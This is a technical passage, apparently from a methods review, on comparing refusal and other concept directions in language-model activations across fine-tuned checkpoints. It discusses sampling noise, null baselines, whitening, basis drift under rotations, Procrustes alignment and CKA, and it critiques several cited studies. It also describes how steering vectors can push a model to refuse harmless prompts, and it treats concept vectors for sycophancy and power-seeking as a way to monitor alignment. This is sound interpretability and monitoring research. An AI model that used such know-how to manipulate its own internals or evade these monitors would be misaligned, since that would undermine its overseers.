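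The team also compared vectors estimated from small samples with one estimated from a pool of 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered harmless ones. Across 100 small samples, the average cosine was 0.96 (range 0.90 to 0.98). A split-half analysis gave 0.92. The two figures fit the attenuation formula, since the large-pool vector has a reliability close to 1 and $\sqrt{0.92} \approx 0.96$. However, a table in the same appendix gives 0.92 for what looks like the large-pool comparison, so the agreement may be partly coincidental.

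The team also subtracted activations on harmless prompts that the model answered from activations on harmless prompts that it refused. Replicates of this vector had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other and about 0.10 with the usual harmful-minus-harmless vector. Correcting for noise gives $0.10/\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.77} \approx 0.12$, which matches the cosine that the team found after averaging the replicates of each vector. The correction barely changes the cosine, so noise doesn't explain why the two "refusal" vectors differ. They measure different things, because only the usual one contrasts harmful with harmless content.

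Changing the source of the prompts had a large effect even when the contrast stayed the same. The team built a reference vector from 161 refused harmful prompts and 194 answered harmless prompts in XSTest. Vectors from the large training pool had an average cosine of 0.70 with it. Sampling noise could account for only a few hundredths of the gap from 1, since vectors from even small XSTest samples agreed with a cosine of 0.986. A researcher who used the training pool for one checkpoint and XSTest for the other could therefore find a cosine of 0.70 even if the model had not been trained in between.

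High reliability means that another sample from the same pool of prompts would give nearly the same direction, but that direction can still depend heavily on what the pool contains. Across directions estimated from 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, pairwise cosines ranged from -0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, between hate speech and assistance with crimes. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. Sorting prompts by outcome is therefore risky when comparing checkpoints, because training can change the mix of categories in each outcome group.

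Vectors for different categories sometimes had similar effects on behaviour despite low cosines between them. Adding any of the 11 vectors at a strength of 100 made the model refuse 88 to 100% of harmless test prompts. The paper concludes that the directions work as a single control knob. But at a strength of 60, the refusal rates ranged from 47 to 100%, so the rates at 100 were close partly because they were near their maximum.

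### The floor for unrelated directions

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. By that standard, a cosine of 0.1 would be strong evidence that the two directions are related.

Activations are anisotropic, meaning that a few components account for much of their variance. This makes uniformly random directions the wrong baseline for a cosine similarity. Suppose one component carries half of the total variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The cosine between two independent random vectors from this distribution has a typical size of about 0.34, more than 20 times the value for uniformly random directions.

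Unlike cosines between random vectors, cosines between directions estimated from unrelated contrasts need not scatter around zero. If harmful prompts are shorter than harmless ones, and informal prompts are shorter than formal ones, both difference-in-means vectors may contain the same component for length. Their cosine will then be positive every time the researcher repeats the experiment, even though refusal has nothing to do with formality.

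A suitable null distribution uses contrasts that have no intended connection with refusal, such as formal versus informal text, questions versus commands, or one subject area versus another. The researcher extracts a few dozen of these vectors from checkpoint $B$ at the same site, with the same number of prompts, and computes their cosines with $A$'s refusal vector. A cosine of 0.7 between the two refusal vectors is strong evidence of similarity if these cosines rarely exceed 0.1, but not if they often reach 0.6. Shuffling the harmful and harmless labels is easier, but it reproduces only the noise and misses systematic differences between prompt sets.

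The same vectors can also show whether a drop is specific to refusal. If the formality directions in $A$ and $B$ also have a cosine of 0.7, and so do the directions for most other contrasts, the change is probably general.

The unrelated contrasts shouldn't share prompts with the refusal contrast. For example, suppose three groups of prompts have mean activations $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Subtracting the third mean from each of the other two gives $(1,0,-1)$ and $(0,1,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.5 only because both subtractions used the third group. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* drew the harmless prompts for ten of its 11 categories from one pool, which may explain some of the similarity between categories. The effect can't be as large as 0.5 everywhere, because the general safety vector had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the four non-safety categories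 that used the same pool.

### The choice of inner product

A large shared component can also hide a real difference between two directions. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of $99/101 \approx 0.98$. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose cosine is 0. If activations vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, the rescaled vectors express each coordinate relative to its ordinary variation. The original vectors use raw units, so the first coordinate dominates their cosine.

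Both are legitimate cosines with different inner products, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. For any positive definite matrix $G$ (one that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length), the cosine of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos_G(a, b) = \frac{a^\top G\, b}{\sqrt{(a^\top G\, a)(b^\top G\, b)}}$$

Ordinary cosine similarity sets the inner-product matrix $G$ to the identity. Whitening uses $G = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the same as rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, then taking the ordinary cosine.

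Cain (2026) argues in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that a network doesn't determine a unique inner product. If the next step computes $Wh$ from an activation $h$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $D$, leaves the output unchanged. But the cosines between activations change, as if one had switched to the inner product given by $G = D^\top D$. Whitening is one choice of $D$.

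Cain tested this on two small image classifiers. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the transformation changed the cosine between pairs of activations by 0.13 on average and left every prediction the same. In a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, the average change was 0.05. In both, about 8 of each activation's 10 nearest neighbours stayed the same.

The argument applies only partly to the residual stream of a transformer, because an arbitrary $D$ would change the result of the rescaling that most current models apply before each attention or MLP step. A rotation can leave the model's outputs unchanged if the weights change to match, but rotations preserve every cosine within a checkpoint, although they can alter cosines between checkpoints. Cain's exact symmetry therefore doesn't show that cosines within a language model are arbitrary. The weaker point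 still applies, because raw coordinates may not weight differences the way later layers do.

Whitening can help when a few components dominate, but comparing checkpoints requires choosing which covariance to use. Suppose the direction is $(1, 1)$ in both checkpoints. Activations have a standard deviation of 1 on both coordinates in the old checkpoint, and of 4 and 1 in the new one. Whitening each vector with its own checkpoint's covariance gives $(1, 1)$ and $(0.25, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.86, even though the direction hasn't changed. Using one covariance matrix for both vectors, either the parent's or a pooled one, avoids this false difference.

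Whitening also changes the ceiling. In raw coordinates, sampling error is largest along the dominant components. After whitening with the true within-group covariance, it is equally large in all $d$ dimensions, and its expected squared length is $2d/n$. With 4,096 dimensions and 128 prompts per group, that is 64. Suppose the group means are 4 standard deviations apart in the whitened space, which is enough to classify about 98% of prompts correctly if the distributions are normal. The true difference vector then has a squared length of 16, and the reliability of its estimate is only $16/(16+64) = 0.2$. A researcher who reports whitened cosines therefore has to compute the reliabilities and the null with the same inner product.

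### A covariance estimated from 600 activations

The true covariance has to be estimated, which is hard when the researcher has fewer activations than the model has dimensions. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a whitened cosine in this situation in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. Afterwards, the 3B model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%. They suspected that learning to reason pushes activations away from safe behaviour.

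To test this, they extracted two vectors from each original model. The safety vector was the mean difference between a fixed refusal and a compliant reply to the same 520 harmful requests. The reasoning vector was the difference between correct reference solutions and the model's own incorrect ones, averaged over four sets of problems. Their whitened cosine was

$$\cos_w(R, S) = \frac{R^\top \Sigma_{\text{reg}}^{-1} S}{\sqrt{R^\top \Sigma_{\text{reg}}^{-1} R}\,\sqrt{S^\top \Sigma_{\text{reg}}^{-1} S}}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{reg}} = \Sigma + 0.001\, I$$

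where $R$ and $S$ are the two vectors. It was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model. In the layers where the team located the safety decision, it averaged about -0.13 in both. They interpret the consistent sign as a small but systematic conflict between reasoning and safety.

The team estimated $\Sigma$ at each layer from 600 activations, half on harmful prompts and half on harmless ones. The 3B model has 2,048 dimensions and the 7B model has 3,584. But 600 points can vary in at most 599 dimensions, so the estimate assigns zero variance to at least 1,449 dimensions in the 3B model and 2,985 in the 7B model. Activations on other inputs may well vary in those dimensions, but the sample contains no information about them.

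A covariance matrix with zero variances has no inverse, so the team added 0.001 to every variance (ridge regularisation). In the inverse, each dimension in which the sample did not vary then has a weight of $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$, more than any dimension in which it did. Suppose 99% of a vector's squared length lies in directions with an estimated variance of 1, and the other 1% lies in dimensions with an estimated variance of 0. After whitening, that 1% accounts for about 91% of the squared length. The cosine may then mostly measure how the two vectors relate in the dimensions where the sample did not vary.

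This is a real possibility, because the 600 activations came from prompts alone, while the two vectors came from conversations that included a reply or a solution. The team notes that the matrix was numerically stable at every layer, which rules out severe rounding problems in the inversion but doesn't show that 600 activations were enough to estimate the variances.

The early layers also suggest that whitening didn't remove every trivial similarity. In the 3B model, the whitened cosine was 0.47 at the first layer, which is too early for the model to have computed much about whether a solution is correct or a reply is safe. The negative values in that model were at most 0.23 in magnitude. The sources of the text may contribute to the similarity, since reference solutions and the model's own mistakes differ in style as well as correctness. The long run of negative layers is also weaker evidence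 than it looks, because adjacent layers share most of the residual stream and so aren't independent tests.

The conflict may still be real. The 7B model's values reached -0.75 in the late layers, and penalising movement along the safety vector during fine-tuning restored safety in both models. The second result is evidence that the safety vector is relevant, but it doesn't test the whitened cosine between the safety and reasoning vectors.

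A sounder estimate would use several times as many activations as dimensions, from the same kind of text as the vectors. If that is impractical, the researcher can compare only the components that can be estimated well from the sample, or repeat the comparison with the constant at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If the cosine changes sign as the constant grows, it gives little information about the model.

### When changes in a direction track behaviour

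Despite these difficulties, measurements on concept vectors can be informative about behaviour. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They compared ordinary SFT with RL on automatically checked answers. For two of the models, they also tested SFT with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Averaged over models and benchmarks, SFT moved alignment scores by 4.96 percentage points and RL by 1.53.

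The team then extracted vectors for seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence) and power-seeking. They read each one at the last input token, at the layer where positive and negative examples separated best. They measured change by dividing the vector's length after training by its length before.

Across trained checkpoints, this ratio correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts, and each correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlation was strongest for power-seeking (-0.95) and weakest for coordination with other AI systems (0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.82). For refusal, it was 0.81 (0.54 to 0.92). Consistent with this pattern, a stronger penalty in the penalised version of SFT brought both the behaviour and the vector lengths closer to the original model's.

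This is good evidence that training changes concept representations and behaviour together. It doesn't validate cosine similarity, because a ratio of lengths doesn't depend on direction. Turning a vector from $(4, 0)$ to $(0, 4)$ would give a ratio of 1 and a cosine of 0, while shrinking the original vector to $(2, 0)$ would give a ratio of 0.5 and a cosine of 1. The ratio can also fall when all activations shrink, because Elcock and colleagues compare raw lengths without dividing by the overall size of the activations.

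A shorter vector went with worse behaviour for five concepts, but with better behaviour for sycophancy and power-seeking. The team suggests that a vector may encode the absence of a behaviour, or that the benchmark's sign may be reversed. The first explanation can't work for this measure, because reversing a vector leaves its length unchanged. Someone monitoring a new concept therefore couldn't judge from a single ratio whether shrinkage is a bad sign, and would need behavioural tests.

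Pooling checkpoints from different models and training methods also makes the correlations hard to interpret. SFT changed both behaviour and representations a lot, while RL changed both only a little, and that difference alone could produce a high correlation even if the ratio predicted nothing among the SFT checkpoints. The confidence intervals are about as wide as 20 independent points would give, but the points here come from only four starting models and may not be independent. Computing correlations within each method and model would be a stricter test, as would checking whether the sycophancy vector predicts sycophancy better than, say, the refusal vector does.

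Even within a single SFT run, some behaviours, including sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered, while the distance between the trained and original models' representations kept growing.

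## When fine-tuning moves the coordinates of the residual stream

Comparing directions from two checkpoints by cosine assumes that each coordinate of the residual stream carries the same information in both, which training doesn't guarantee. Two checkpoints can give exactly the same outputs while storing everything along different axes, and the cosine between their refusal vectors then gives no information about refusal. This change in coordinates, called basis drift, is probably small between a parent and a lightly fine-tuned child. The extreme case still matters because it also invalidates the usual alternative to a cosine, testing the old vector in the new model.

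### A rotated twin

Most current language models normalise the stream before each attention or MLP step and again before the final output matrix. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, given by the vector $\gamma$. The next step is always multiplication by a matrix $W$, so replacing $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ folds the gains into the matrix without changing any output.

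*SliceGPT* (2024), which describes a way to shrink models by deleting rows and columns of their matrices, contains a theorem about such networks. Take any orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation or reflection, so that $Q^\top Q = I$) and build a twin of the model in two steps:

1. Replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $QW$. These are the token embeddings and the output matrices of attention and the MLP.
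2. Replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WQ^\top$. These produce the queries, keys and values of attention, the inputs of the MLP, and the model's final output.

The twin gives the same output as the original for every prompt. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a compact proof. Suppose that at some layer the original's stream is $h$ and the twin's is $Qh$. This is true at the start, because the twin's embeddings are the original ones multiplied by $Q$. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so $N(Qh) = QN(h)$, and a reading matrix in the twin computes

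$$WQ^\top N(Qh) = WQ^\top Q\,N(h) = W N(h),$$

which is exactly what it computes in the original. Attention and the MLP therefore work with the same internal values in both models. Where the original adds $u$ to the stream, the twin adds $Qu$, and its new stream is $Qh + Qu = Q(h+u)$. The relation carries over to the next layer, and so on up to the output matrix, where $Q$ cancels for the last time.

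A concept vector computed from average activations rotates with them, so $r$ in the original model becomes $Qr$ in the twin. In a two-coordinate model, a quarter turn takes $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, and the cosine between these vectors is 0. With 4,096 coordinates and a random $Q$, the cosine will be close to 0 for almost any concept, even though the twin retains all the information in the original.

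Using the original's vector in the twin fails too. Adding it gives

$$Qh + \alpha r = Q(h + \alpha Q^\top r),$$

which has the same effect as adding $Q^\top r$ in the original, and for a random $Q$ that is an unrelated direction. A probe with weights $w$ has the same problem, because its score in the twin is $w \cdot Qh = (Q^\top w) \cdot h$. Suppose the original two-coordinate model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 1. The twin then refuses when its second coordinate does. Adding $(2, 0)$ to a harmless activation at $(0, 0)$ leaves the second coordinate at 0, so the twin still answers. Adding the rotated vector $(0, 2)$ makes it refuse.

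If the old vector works in the new checkpoint, the coordinates it depends on have stayed in place. A failure is harder to interpret because either the concept or the coordinates may have changed.

Rotated copies of models also exist in practice. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same theorem to rotate a model's weights so that 4-bit numbers can represent the model more accurately. A researcher who compares vectors from a model with those from a copy compressed this way could find a cosine near 0, even though the weights are nominally the same.

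In some architectures, the symmetry is only partial. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output as well as its input, and OLMo 2 normalises only the output. The gains then multiply individual coordinates just before the addition to the stream, so they can't be folded into a later matrix, and $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)Q$ generally differs from $Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs still gives a model that computes exactly the same function, but most rotations don't. LayerNorm, common in older models, also subtracts the average of all coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction with equal values in every coordinate. An exact rotation must keep that line in place, which is a weak restriction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

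An exact twin must also use the same rotation $Q$ at every layer. Each layer adds to the stream it receives, so changing the rotation between layers would require multiplying the stream itself by an extra matrix, which ordinary transformers don't do. If a researcher's estimates of the rotation clearly differ between layers, the cause is either estimation error or a real change in what the model computes.

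### Why fine-tuning tends to keep the coordinates

Two models trained from different random starting weights need not share the same axes. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's axes. Rotating those axes and adjusting the weights to match leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along such a rotation. Common optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, which can cause some rotation as a side effect.

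A large rotation would also require a large change in the weights. If fine-tuning did nothing except rotate a writing matrix $W$, the size of the change would be

$$\|QW - W\|_F^2 = 2(1 - c)\,\|W\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The number $c$ is the average cosine between what the matrix writes before and after the rotation, with more weight on the directions it writes to most strongly. If the matrix has changed by 2% of its own size, $c$ is 0.9998. Even a 10% change gives 0.995. For $c$ to fall to 0.7, the matrix would have to change by 77% of its size.

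Researchers can check whether fine-tuning moved the coordinates by comparing the two checkpoints' weights, without running any prompts. The embedding and output matrices are especially informative, because a rotation of the whole residual stream has to change both. Many parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods leave these matrices frozen, which rules out such a rotation.

A small change in the weights limits how far the coordinates drift, but it can still change how the model uses a concept. For example, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary examples and greatly changed how often it followed misleading cues.

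### How far real checkpoints drift

The most direct measurement comes from pretraining. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied Pythia-70m, a six-layer model with 512 coordinates whose developers released nine copies trained from different random seeds, along with checkpoints from many stages of training. He used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few active features. An SAE trained on one checkpoint can rebuild another's activations only if both use similar coordinates. He scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

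McCann compared layer 3 at steps 3,000 and 143,000 (the final step) of a single training run. An SAE scored 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on and -0.86 on the other. After he rotated the other checkpoint's activations to match, it scored 0.73, so much of the apparent difference was in the coordinates. The remaining gap to 0.907 could come from rescaling or from what the model learned between the two steps. Rotation may not explain all of the improvement, because he fitted it to mean-centered activations, and a shift in the mean could have lowered the first score.

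He reports the size of the rotation $R$ as $\|R - I\|_F = 16.81$, compared with about 32 for a random rotation, and describes the drift as about half of that between separately trained models. A cosine is easier to interpret. For a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the average cosine with its own rotated version is

$$1 - \frac{\|R - I\|_F^2}{2d} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{1024} \approx 0.72.$$

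Drift of this size could reduce the cosine similarity between two refusal vectors to about 0.7, even if both vectors were estimated perfectly and the concept had not changed.

The distance from $I$ can exaggerate drift, however, as McCann's other test within one run suggests. In a tiny model with 64 coordinates that checks sequences of brackets, an SAE transferred well between steps 30,000 and 58,000 without any rotation, with explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95 at all seven sites. Yet at the input embedding $\|R - I\|_F$ was 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected for a random rotation. This is probably because the activations there span few dimensions. The task has nine meaningful tokens and the position code adds six dimensions, so they span at most 15 of the 64. The data don't determine how $R$ acts on the other 49, and an arbitrary rotation of those alone would give a distance of about 9.9.

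The coordinates of the nine separately trained Pythia models were almost completely mismatched. Average explained variance ranged from -2.11 to 0.75 across sites without rotation, and from 0.85 to 0.99 with it. The average $\|R - I\|_F$ was 31.99, and the rotations looked random in a further statistical test.

McCann also matched each feature's output vector in one model's SAE with the most similar vector in another's, and found average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at the intermediate layers. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models' axes, because the best match among about 4,000 unrelated vectors in 512 dimensions would then have a cosine of only about 0.16. The cosines might be high because the SAEs started from the same random values and kept many of them, but this is a guess. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the explained variances are better evidence than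 the feature cosines.

McCann also applied steering vectors from one Pythia model to others without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' output distributions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction, so the result doesn't show that the effect reversed. A vector in the wrong coordinates can still disrupt a model, so a cross-application test has to measure the intended behaviour and not just any change in output.

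The Pythia checkpoints are a poor guide to fine-tuning. Step 3,000 comes about 2% of the way through training, soon after the learning rate peaked, when the model still had most of its learning to do. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and usually uses a much lower learning rate and far less text. McCann describes the comparison as a single data point, from one layer of one small model.

Drift on this scale matters for studies that follow a concept through pretraining. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and counted how many of its labelled features were active at earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% were active in the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% at the end. They interpret this as the gradual emergence of knowledge, but they describe no alignment between checkpoints, so a concept stored along other axes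 would have counted as absent. The share of active features also fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000. They suggest that the features may have been reorganised during the dip, which would look much like drift.

Drift appears to be much smaller in fine-tuned models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared Gemma 3 1B with four copies, each fine-tuned on a single task. The cosine similarity between the original's activations and each copy's stayed above 0.96 at every layer, which rules out a general rotation. Laubrock's probes kept nearly all of their accuracy on text positions after post-training, which would be very unlikely if the axes had moved far.

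A high cosine between whole activations is weaker evidence about individual concepts, because a few large components can dominate it. When the same study passed the activations through an SAE trained on the original model, the cosine between the resulting features fell steeply as fine-tuning progressed. The SAE may magnify small changes because it switches features on and off at thresholds, but the drop may also reflect real changes in components too small to affect the raw cosine.

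Some papers use "rotation" in other senses. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits how far training turns the main singular vectors of each weight matrix, which are the input and output directions along which the matrix acts most strongly. In a rotated twin, these vectors turn together across all matrices that use the stream. Fine-tuning can turn them in a single matrix, which changes the computation but not the coordinates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), rotation means the angle between a base model's safety direction and its successor's, measured on identical raw text. This angle can come from basis drift, a change in the concept, or both.

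### Shifts and changes of scale

Rotation is only one way for activations to move. A simple model of the others is

$$h_B \approx s R\,h_A + t,$$

where $t$ is a translation shared by all prompts and $s$ a change of overall scale. Averaging over harmful and harmless prompts and subtracting gives

$$r_B \approx (sR\,\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} + t) - (sR\,\bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} + t) = sR\,r_A.$$

The translation cancels, and the scale changes the vector's length but not its orientation. Neither affects the cosine. For someone who takes the old vector or probe into the new checkpoint, the consequences vary:

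| Change | Cosine between the vectors | How the old probe ranks prompts | The old probe's cut-off | Effect of adding the old vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Same | Same | Can be wrong | About the same |
| Uniform rescaling | Same | Same | Can be wrong | Too weak or too strong |
| Uneven rescaling | Can fall | Can change | Can be wrong | Can change |
| Rotation | Can fall to 0 | Can become random | Can be wrong | Can disappear |

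Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate and flags anything above 1, with harmful prompts averaging 2 and harmless ones 0. If fine-tuning adds 1.5 to that coordinate for every prompt, every score rises equally, so the AUC is unchanged. But the average harmless prompt now scores 1.5, so the probe flags it. Raising the cut-off to 2.5 would fix the problem in this case.

Uniform rescaling of the residual stream is almost as exact a symmetry as rotation. If every matrix that writes to the stream is doubled, the stream doubles too, and RMSNorm removes the factor of two before any component reads it. The outputs change only by the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$, but a steering vector of the old length has half its former effect.

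The translation cancels only if it is the same for both groups of prompts. If fine-tuning moves harmful prompts by $t_1$ and harmless ones by $t_2$, the concept vector gains $t_1 - t_2$, which is a real change in how the model separates them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) subtracts each prompt's activation before fine-tuning from its activation afterwards, averages these changes, and measures the cosine between each change and the average. If nearly all the changes resemble the average in both direction and length, fine-tuning has mostly shifted the activations by roughly the same vector.

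There is some reason to expect fine-tuning to shift activations. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that a cosine describing the geometry of the output matrix differed by only 0.0003 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The paper suggests that alignment training instead changes where activations lie relative to that matrix, but leaves a direct comparison of the activations to future work.

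### Telling drift from a change in one concept

The quickest diagnostic is to run both checkpoints on the same neutral text, such as encyclopedia paragraphs with no chat template, and compare activations token by token. The difference between the checkpoints' mean activations estimates the translation, and the ratio of typical activation sizes after subtracting each mean estimates the scale. If the centred activations also have cosines close to 1 between checkpoints, including in the smaller components, the coordinates have otherwise stayed the same and no further correction is needed.

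Control concepts test the same thing using the same kind of vector as the one being studied. The unrelated contrasts that set the floor for a cosine can also serve as controls if fine-tuning is unlikely to have altered them. Examples are French versus English text and past versus present tense. If the cosine for refusal drops between checkpoints and most of the controls show the same drop, the cause is probably general drift. Truthfulness is another candidate, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found the truthfulness direction far more stable than the refusal direction.

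Another check is to compare the angles between concepts within each checkpoint, since a rotation preserves them all. This doesn't require comparing coordinates across checkpoints. Suppose the refusal vector in the old checkpoint has cosines of 0.4 with toxicity, 0.2 with formality and 0.1 with tense. The same three values in the new checkpoint would be consistent with pure rotation, even if the refusal vectors from the two checkpoints had a cosine of 0. If the cosine with toxicity fell to 0.1 and the angles between the controls stayed the same, the change would be specific to refusal. Using more controls makes the test better, because a few controls cover only a few of the dimensions in which a vector can change.

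In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) took this idea further by representing each direction as a list of its cosines with a model's activations on 300 neutral prompts. These lists can be compared even between models of different widths. For ten concepts, the lists from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models had an average cosine of 0.79, but the average between Gemma and the other four was only 0.19. They chose each model's layer to maximise this agreement, so the 0.79 is probably somewhat too high. The method could also compare checkpoints, but they tested it only on separate models.

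To correct for a rotation instead of only detecting it, researchers use Procrustes alignment. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two checkpoints' centred activations on the same token $i$, it finds the orthogonal matrix that minimises the total squared error:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_i \|R a_i - b_i\|^2 = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i b_i a_i^\top = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The last expression is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a scaling. The researcher then compares $Rr_A$ with $r_B$.

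A rotation can be enough to align activations even between models with very different training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned language models that had each been trained on a single language. For English and French, rotated activations matched the right counterpart 98.1% of the time at the best layer. More flexible maps, including a small neural network, did no better. For checkpoints of a single model, there is therefore little reason to start with anything more flexible than a rotation.

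### Measures that ignore rotation

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular way to compare representations without fitting a map. With each checkpoint's centred activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ or $Y$, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether prompts with similar activations in one checkpoint also have similar activations in the other. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations doesn't change it, so a model and a rotated copy of that model always have a CKA of 1. A high CKA is therefore not enough to conclude that a vector from the old checkpoint will work in the new one.

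*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung et al., 2026) compares two image models with the same architecture but different training data. CKA between corresponding layers was high, but the cosine similarity between the two models' activations on the same images was very low until they were aligned with a Procrustes rotation estimated from 100 samples.

CKA can also miss the loss of a concept. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 on one coordinate and 1 on another, and the second carries the concept. If fine-tuning replaces the second coordinate with unrelated values of the same variance, CKA is still $100^2/(100^2 + 1^2) \approx 0.9999$.

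For the same reason, CKA is a poor check on a fitted rotation. An orthogonal map preserves the geometry of the original activations by construction, even when it matches the two models badly. In another part of their study, Sawmya and colleagues used Procrustes alignment to compare Pythia models of different sizes. They assessed it with CKA and a similar score, and took high values as a sign that the map had preserved the original geometry.

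### Maps that create agreement

Alignment removes false differences, but it can also remove real ones. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has over 8 million free parameters, and with few prompts it can match almost anything. Suppose the activations of two unrelated models are random vectors that vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. On the data used to fit it, the best rotation would give roughly these average cosines:

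| Activations used to fit the rotation | Average cosine on those activations | On new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 40,960 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 409,600 | 0.08 | 0 |

Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, so the problem is less severe for a given number of activations. But tokens from the same prompt resemble each other, so 40,000 tokens from 100 prompts provide much less information than 40,000 independent ones.

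An unrestricted linear map $W$ is worse because it can usually match every fitting prompt's activation exactly when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. It then also maps model A's average harmful and harmless activations to model B's, so $Wr_A = r_B$ with a cosine of exactly 1. Fitting $W$ on the same 256 prompts used to extract the vectors would therefore usually give this result whether or not the refusal direction survived.

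The prompts used to fit the map should therefore exclude the concept being tested. On new neutral prompts, the map should clearly do better than both a map fitted to shuffled pairs and no map. If it doesn't do better than no map, the coordinates probably haven't moved enough to need correction. The map should also bring the control concepts, which were not used to fit it, back into agreement. Its effect on refusal means little unless it passes these tests. If the controls rise to 0.95 and refusal stays at 0.5, the map has accounted for the drift and something about refusal has changed.

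Neutral text, such as encyclopedia paragraphs, may produce activations that hardly vary along the refusal direction. The data then barely determine how $R$ should treat that direction, as with the 49 unused dimensions in McCann's tiny model. The fitted rotation may turn the refusal vector almost at random and make an intact direction look lost. More varied text helps. If the checkpoints share a starting point, the researcher can also add $\lambda I$ to the matrix $\sum_i b_i a_i^\top$ before decomposing it. This penalises distance from the identity, so $R$ moves a direction only when the data support the change.

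A linear map that isn't restricted to rotations can amplify a weak component of the old checkpoint's activations to predict a strong one in the new checkpoint. Accurate predictions on new data therefore show that the information was available in both checkpoints, but not that it was equally strong or served the same function.

### What happens to an affine map's offset

Between models of different widths, researchers often use an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed offset. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted one from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B:

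$$h_T \approx A h_S + p$$

They fit the map on 10 million tokens of general text, which is ample for 2,305 parameters per output coordinate, and extracted their steering vectors from separate data. This avoids the overfitting described above.

The offset $p$ is a translation, so it should cancel for a difference-in-means vector $v$, as $t$ did, and leave only $Av$. But the paper gives the mapped steering vector as $Av + p$, which is correct for an activation but not for a difference between activations. This formula adds the same vector $p$ to every concept vector. If $A$ leaves $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ unchanged and $p = (0, 0, 3)$, the mapped vectors are $(1, 0, 3)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$. Their cosine is 0.9, although the original vectors are perpendicular. Reversing $v$ also no longer reverses the mapped vector, because $-v$ maps to $-Av + p$ instead of $-(Av + p)$. Kim and Han treat activations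 and directions differently, subtracting a model's average activation only from individual activations.

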